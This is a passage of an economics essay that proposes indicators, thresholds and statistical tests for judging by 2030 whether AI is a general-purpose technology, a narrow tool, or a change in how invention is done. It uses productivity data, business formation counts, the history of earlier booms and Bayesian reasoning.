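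These results will arrive slowly. By November 2026 the Census Bureau had counted new employers only among applications filed up to the end of 2023, so on the same schedule the count for applications filed in October 2026 will appear in late 2029. Gallacher points out that studying survival and job growth will also require the bureau's confidential records on individual firms. When researchers get access, the most useful comparison will be of new firms in user industries, such as clinics, builders and insurers, with firms founded in those industries a decade earlier, at the same age. Software companies should go in a separate group, because both hypotheses predict they will do well.

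## What each hypothesis predicts by 2030

By the end of 2030, the Census Bureau's counts of business applications that became employers will probably cover only applications filed through 2027. Most other evidence on AI will arrive sooner, but each series has its own delay. A useful prediction for 2030 therefore has to rely on data that will exist by then, and it also needs a threshold.

### Six indicators and their thresholds

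An asterisk marks a threshold that comes from published work or follows from it by simple arithmetic. The other thresholds are proposals that no study has tested.

| Indicator | General-purpose technology | Narrow tool | Change in how invention is done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth of use: firms using AI in 2025 that now use it in four or more business functions | Rises from 43% to at least 65% by 2030 | Stays below 50% through 2030 | Rises to at least 50% by 2030 |
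| Users' complementary investment: firms with three years of AI use that recently trained staff or changed workflows for it | At least 40% in 2030 | Falls below 15% by 2030 | Research spending rises above 4.1% of GDP by 2030* |
| Industry pattern of TFP, compared with each industry's own past | Heavy AI investors outside technology gain at least 0.7 points a year on light ones by 2028 | Gap stays below 0.3 points a year through 2028 | Growth in chemicals, drugs and electronics rises by at least 1 point a year by 2028 |
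| Entry in user industries: new employers in health care, construction and insurance | At least 15% more from 2027 applications than from 2023 ones | Within 5% of the 2023 level | At least 15% more in science-based industries, within 5% elsewhere |
| Knock-on inventions | Share of research job postings in chemicals, farming and construction that ask for AI skills doubles from 2026 to 2030 | That share rises by less than a quarter by 2030 | Research output per dollar in laboratory fields holds steady from 2026 to 2030 instead of falling by a fifth* |
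| Aggregate TFP | Grows about 1.0% a year through 2030 and speeds up later* | Grows 1.2% a year by the start of 2030* | Grows at least 2.3% a year by the start of 2030, and the rate is rising* |

The TFP thresholds come from Korinek and colleagues, but matching their scenarios to the hypotheses takes some judgment. Their modest scenario fits a narrow tool well. Their substantial scenario gives the 2.3% in the last column, although nearly all of its gain comes from automating existing work. A general-purpose technology that spread unusually fast could produce the same figure. The general-purpose column uses their 1.0% for an economy without AI, because steam, electricity and computers all took decades to raise growth. A narrow tool could therefore show slightly higher TFP growth in 2030 than a general-purpose technology, because it raises productivity quickly, while users of a general-purpose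 technology may still be reorganizing their work around it.

The figure for research spending also comes from their model. Research was 3.5% of US GDP in 2024, and in the model, that share must reach 4.1% by 2030 just to keep ideas growing at their old rate without AI. If AI makes research more productive, firms should want to do more than that. Analysts would have to subtract AI companies' own research, which could push the total past 4.1% even if no one else's research had changed.

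The prediction about research output starts from Bloom and colleagues' finding that research productivity halves about every 13 years, which means it falls about 19% over four years.

Korinek and colleagues also publish a measure of breadth, the share of all work tasks done with AI. They put it at about 1.4% in mid-2026, because AI could noticeably affect 14% of tasks and people used it for about a tenth of those. In their scenarios, the share reaches 4%, 12% or 30% by 2030. These would be better thresholds than a count of business functions if a statistical agency measured the share regularly, but none does. Korinek and colleagues had to estimate it from records of how people use Claude and from the Census Bureau's survey of firms.

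### When the figures arrive

| Indicator | Data series | Delay | Latest data at the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth of use | Census Bureau's survey of AI use | A few weeks | Autumn 2030 |
| Complementary investment | The same survey's questions on training and workflows, and the national accounts for research spending | One to several months | 2030 |
| Industry TFP | Federal industry accounts | About 16 months | 2028 |
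| New employers | Census Bureau's business formation counts | About three years | Applications filed in 2027 |
| Knock-on inventions | Online job postings, and physical measures such as crop yields | Weeks for postings, a year or more for research output | 2030 for postings, about 2029 for research output |
| Aggregate TFP | Annual series from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), and the San Francisco Fed's quarterly series | Two to three months | 2029 for the annual series, third quarter of 2030 for the quarterly one |

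The first two series can serve as tests only if the Census Bureau asks firms when they began using AI. The Bureau has to start asking soon, because firms asked in 2030 may not remember.

The delay in the industry accounts is more serious because anyone judging AI at the end of 2030 will have industry TFP only through 2028. If AI is a general-purpose technology, many firms will still be reorganizing that year. Finding no TFP gap between heavy and light investors in 2028 would therefore count against the general-purpose view, but less than the same result for 2032.

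### Why national TFP is the weakest test

TFP matters more to long-run living standards than any other measure in the table, but it is the least informative over the next few years because its growth varies so much from year to year. *Data-Driven Learning About Trend Productivity Growth* (Goto, Jacobs and van Norden, 2025) reports that the standard deviation of annual US TFP growth was 1.2 percentage points in the government's first-released figures and 1.7 points in the latest revised data. The five annual growth rates for 2021–25 on FRED have a standard deviation of 1.8 points, so recent growth has been no less volatile.

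Averaging several years reduces the noise, but slowly. The standard error of an average is the typical size of its chance error:

standard error = 1.7 ÷ √5 = 0.76 points for a five-year average

Economists usually want an effect of at least two standard errors before they rule out chance. The number of years needed to see a given rise in growth is therefore:

years = (2 × standard deviation ÷ rise)²

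(2 × 1.7 ÷ 0.5)² = 6.8² = 46 years

If AI began adding half a point to TFP growth in 2023, the national figures would not clearly show it until the late 2060s. The answer depends heavily on the size of the effect:

| Points AI adds to TFP growth each year | Years to detect, revised data (1.7) | Years to detect, first releases (1.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (modest scenario at the start of 2030) | 289 | 144 |
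| 0.5 | 46 | 23 |
| 1.3 (substantial scenario) | 7 | 3 |
| 6.3 (extreme scenario) | 1 | 1 |

These numbers are optimistic. When the true rise equals exactly two standard errors, the estimate falls below that threshold half the time. Economists would need 91 years of data to have an 80% chance of detecting a half-point rise, because the rise must be about 2.8 times the standard error. The formula also assumes that the errors in different years are unrelated, but Goto and colleagues found that cyclical swings carry over somewhat from one year to the next, which makes an average of consecutive years less precise.

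Measuring AI's effect on total factor productivity (TFP) also requires an estimate of how fast TFP would have grown without AI. Bureau of Labor Statistics figures show that TFP in private business outside farming grew 0.9% a year in 1990–2000, 1.3% in 2000–07, 0.6% in 2007–19 and 1.0% in 2019–25. Growth of 1.1% a year over the next five years would be 0.5 points faster than in 2007–19 but only 0.1 points faster than in 2019–25. The 0.4-point difference between these two baselines is as large as the effect economists are looking for.

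In the substantial scenario, growth speeds up gradually, so the five-year average stays low even though the last year looks impressive. TFP ends up 3.1% higher than without AI at the start of 2030, or about 0.6 points a year over 2025–29, less than one standard error. In the modest scenario the total is 0.7%, or about 0.14 points a year. If chance errors follow a bell curve, the likelihood ratio for a result that exactly matches the substantial scenario is:

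gap between the scenarios = (0.62 − 0.14) ÷ 0.76 = 0.63 standard errors

likelihood ratio = e^(0.63² ÷ 2) = 1.2

Such a result would hardly change anyone's mind. The extreme scenario would be easy to detect, because it raises average growth by about 2.7 percentage points a year, or 3.5 standard errors.

Labor productivity is somewhat better for detecting a boom as large as past ones. Chad Syverson, writing for the think tank Economic Innovation Group (2026), says past general-purpose technologies raised annual productivity growth by 1 to 1.5 percentage points for a decade or two. Goto and colleagues put the standard deviation of annual labor productivity growth at 1.5 points in revised data, so a boom of that size would take four to nine years to detect. But labor productivity may rise only because workers have more equipment. The forecasts Sytsma cites range from 0.1 to 1.5 points a year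 through 2040, and only those near the top of the range would show up in national data by the early 2030s.

### How long economists took to see the 1990s boom

The computer boom was as large as these calculations require, yet professional forecasters took about five years to recognize it. Economists now date the pickup in productivity growth to the mid-1990s. *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth* (Edge, Laubach and Williams, 2004) collects the estimates of long-run US labor productivity growth that three groups published each January or February.

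| Estimated long-run growth, % a year | 1995 | 1997 | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional Budget Office | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| White House Council of Economic Advisers | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| Survey of Professional Forecasters | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.6 |

The forecasters' growth estimates were lower in 1997 than in 1995, when the boom was already starting. Most of the increase came in 2000, partly because of revisions to the data. The forecasters were still optimistic in 2004, just before growth fell back to about 1.5% a year. Forecasters also missed the slowdown of the 1970s. White House economists expected long-run growth of 2.8% a year in 1970 and did not lower their estimate to 1.5% until 1979.

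Edge and colleagues found that a simple rule reproduces this behavior well. Each year, forecasters move their estimate by a fixed fraction of the latest surprise:

new estimate = old estimate + 0.115 × (this year's growth − old estimate)

This rule is sensible when most surprises are temporary, but it adjusts slowly. Suppose AI raised the true trend from 1.5% to 2.5% at the start of 2023, and growth was exactly 2.5% every year after that. A forecaster using this rule would estimate the trend at 1.9% by the end of 2026 and 2.1% by the end of 2030, taking nearly six years to close half the gap. The right fraction is uncertain. With 0.22, the highest value Edge and colleagues considered, closing half the gap takes just under three years.

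Other data can help economists recognize a change in the productivity trend sooner. Kahn and Rich (2003) found that productivity data alone were not enough to identify one, so they added workers' pay and consumer spending, both adjusted for inflation and measured per hour of work. In theory these grow in line with productivity over the long run, so a true change in the trend should appear in all three. In *Tracking Productivity in Real Time*, a 2006 article for the New York Fed, Kahn and Rich ran this model on the data that economists had in each year of the 1990s and found that it would have detected the boom within two years.

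The model did worse on the next change. From mid-2005 it showed signs of a return to slow growth because pay was growing slowly. The signs faded after the government revised pay growth upward, and in November 2006 Kahn and Rich concluded that the underlying trend was still strong. We now know that the slowdown had already begun.

This method depends on pay keeping up with productivity, and AI could also change that. In Korinek and colleagues' substantial scenario, AI raises the average wage by only 2.1% by 2030, about a quarter as much as it raises GDP, because much of the gain goes to the owners of equipment and software. Anyone using this method would then mistake slow wage growth for a sign that the boom wasn't real. Consumer spending would be a better guide in that case, although wealthy owners tend to spend a smaller share of extra income than workers do.

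### How far the figures move afterwards

Revisions to productivity data make early judgments harder. Goto and colleagues found that the typical difference between the first and latest figures for annual TFP growth was 0.57 of the standard deviation of the first releases. That standard deviation was 1.2 percentage points, so the typical difference was about 0.7 points. For labor productivity growth, it was 0.63 of a standard deviation of 1.6 points, or about 1 point. Revisions made more than five years after the first release were still around 0.4 points for TFP growth.

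Productivity estimates can change quickly. In March 2026 BLS reported that labor productivity had grown at an annual rate of 2.8% in the fourth quarter of 2025. Its later figure was 1.8%, according to Used Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4*.

The Congressional Budget Office's estimates of underlying TFP growth have changed even more. Its early estimate for 2010 was 1.2%, which it raised to 3.0% in 2021, mostly because it had changed its view of how much of the growth in 2010 was cyclical. Its estimate for 2008 fell from 1.2% to below zero. Anyone who used the early estimates to judge a technology would have been badly misled about both years.

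The productivity series that Fernald (2012) described in *A Quarterly, Utilization-Adjusted Series on Total Factor Productivity* can also change when economists revise their estimates of how intensively firms use workers and machines.

Better statistics would solve only part of the problem. Goto and colleagues found that having every revision to a year's data removed only about a fifth of the uncertainty about that year's TFP trend, while twelve more years of data removed nearly two-thirds. Their early estimates showed changes in the trend a few years late, sometimes showed false changes around recessions, and stabilized after about five years. On that schedule, economists will have a reasonably firm estimate of the 2030 trend around 2035.

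### Comparing industries, plants and firms

Comparisons within the economy are more sensitive than national figures. A recession or a revision to GDP affects heavy and light users of AI alike, so much of it cancels out when researchers compare the two groups. AI's effect is also larger among heavy users than in the country as a whole. And there are many more observations, since a country has only one TFP figure a year but thousands of factories.

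Suppose AI adds 0.5 points a year to national TFP growth and, as in the J-curve example, half of the effect falls on industries producing a fifth of output. Those industries grow 1.25 points a year faster and the others about 0.31, a gap of 0.94. The calculation below compares the chances of detecting this effect over five years. It assumes that growth rates vary by 2 points among industries and 10 points among plants, once researchers account for their past performance:

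| Comparison | Effect, points a year | Standard error | Effect ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| National TFP growth with its normal rate | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.7 |
| 12 heavy-using industries with 48 others | 0.94 | 0.65 | 1.5 |
| 10,000 heavy-using plants with 10,000 others | 0.94 | 0.14 | 6.6 |

Industry data are better than national data but can still be inconclusive. Syverson compared the change in each broad US sector's contribution to productivity growth since 2007–19 with the sector's use of AI. Sectors that used more AI tended to improve more, but the relationship was too weak to rule out chance, mainly because retail productivity accelerated although few retailers used AI. The correlation more than doubled when he left retail out, but he warned against relying on that result because researchers can support almost any conclusion by dropping an inconvenient sector from such a small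 group.

Industry comparisons helped economists understand the computer boom, but they came too late for their greater sensitivity to help much. Kahn and Rich recount that in 2000 Robert Gordon attributed about half of the productivity acceleration to the business cycle and argued that much of the rest was confined to the information technology industry. In 2002 the economist Kevin Stiroh found that the acceleration had spread to industries that invested in computers, so it was unlikely to be only cyclical. His evidence came about seven years after the boom began and two years after forecasters had raised their estimates.

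Comparisons of firms have different weaknesses. Part of a firm's gain may come from taking customers from rivals. Well-run firms may adopt AI earlier, and they would have grown faster even without it. If AI helps heavy and light users equally, for example by making software cheaper for everyone, a comparison between them will miss the gain. Firm data can establish that AI raises productivity, and for which users, but national data are still needed to confirm how much it adds overall.

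### Whether early adopters dip and then overtake

The most informative test would be to follow early heavy adopters for several years and check whether they first fall behind similar firms and then pass them.

Researchers would match each firm that adopted AI heavily in 2023–25 with one that had the same industry, size, age and productivity record but adopted late or not at all. They would track output per hour and total factor productivity at both firms every year through 2030. The Census Bureau has most of the data they need, since it has asked firms about AI since 2023 and keeps confidential records of their sales and payrolls. The main thing missing is each firm's adoption date, which McElheran and colleagues also lacked in their study of factories.

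These are proposed thresholds for the early adopters' productivity, compared with their matched firms:

| | 2024–26 | 2028 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose technology | 1% to 3% lower | About equal | At least 3% higher, with the lead growing |
| Narrow tool | About 1% higher | About 1% higher | About equal, because late adopters have bought the same tool |
| Change in how invention is done | About equal | Higher at firms that do research | At least 3% higher at firms that do research, about equal elsewhere |

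A dip alone wouldn't favor the general-purpose view, because a firm that wastes money on AI would also see one. A later lead that keeps growing would be stronger evidence, since narrow tools would rarely produce it. If the early adopters are still behind in 2030, supporters of the general-purpose view could ask for more time, but they would have to explain why even the most committed users had gained nothing in five to seven years.

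Many of the matched firms will also adopt AI before 2030 and have a dip too, which would make the early adopters look better than they are. Researchers should remove a matched firm from the comparison once it starts using AI heavily. If nearly every large firm does so by 2028, the test will work only for smaller ones.

The study should also include firms that closed, subtract purchases of AI services from sales, and use accurate working hours. *Employees using AI are working faster, but the economy isn't more efficient* (Bove, 2026) describes research on 200 employees at an American technology company. AI saved them time on individual tasks, but they filled it with other work, took fewer breaks and worked longer. If a firm still records a forty-hour week for salaried staff who do this, the unrecorded hours will make its output per hour look higher than it is.

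### Combining the indicators

Bayes' rule turns several results into one judgment by multiplying the prior odds by each likelihood ratio. The probabilities below are invented to show the method:

| Observation by 2030 | Chance if AI is general-purpose | Chance if AI is a narrow tool | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-time users keep investing in reorganization | 60% | 20% | 3 |
| National TFP growth stays near 1% | 70% | 70% | 1 |
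| More new employers in user industries | 60% | 30% | 2 |

Someone who starts with even odds and sees all three would calculate:

1 × 3 × 1 × 2 = 6, or 6 to 1

6 ÷ (6 + 1) = 86%

People will start from very different odds. In Korinek and colleagues' August 2026 survey of 10,980 American adults, about 30% expected AI to save no time even on tasks suited to it, while 49% expected it to at least halve the time. Evidence six times as likely under the general-purpose view as under the narrow-tool view would move a skeptic's odds for the general-purpose view from 1 to 4 (20%) to 6 to 4 (60%).

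These observations probably aren't independent, as the multiplication requires. Easy credit and enthusiasm for AI could lead established firms to spend more and founders to open more firms in the same years, even if AI is a narrow tool. Suppose new employers rise in three-quarters of the cases where a narrow tool comes with continued investment, and in four-fifths of such cases for a general-purpose technology:

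both observations, general-purpose: 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.48

both observations, narrow tool: 0.20 × 0.75 = 0.15

0.48 ÷ 0.15 = 3.2

Each observation is as informative by itself as before, but together they give odds of 3.2 to 1 instead of 6 to 1, because the rise in new employers adds almost nothing to the evidence from investment. The probability falls from 86% to 76%, and the skeptic ends at 44%.

Adding a third measure of enthusiasm, such as the number of AI patents, would help even less. It would be better to add a result with different causes and sources of error, such as whether early adopters overtake similar firms in productivity. Enthusiasm can make a firm spend more on AI but can't easily make it produce more per hour.

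Most of these indicators also do little to separate the general-purpose view from the view that AI changes how invention is done. Suppose the same three observations have chances of 50%, 50% and 60% if AI changes invention. If each hypothesis starts with a one-third chance and the observations are treated as independent for simplicity, seeing all three gives probabilities of 57% for a general-purpose technology, 34% for a change in invention and 9% for a narrow tool. Suppose research output per dollar also holds steady in laboratory fields, and the chance of this is 50% if AI changes invention, 15% if it is only general-purpose and 10% if it is narrow. The probability that AI has changed how invention is done then rises from 34% to 64%.
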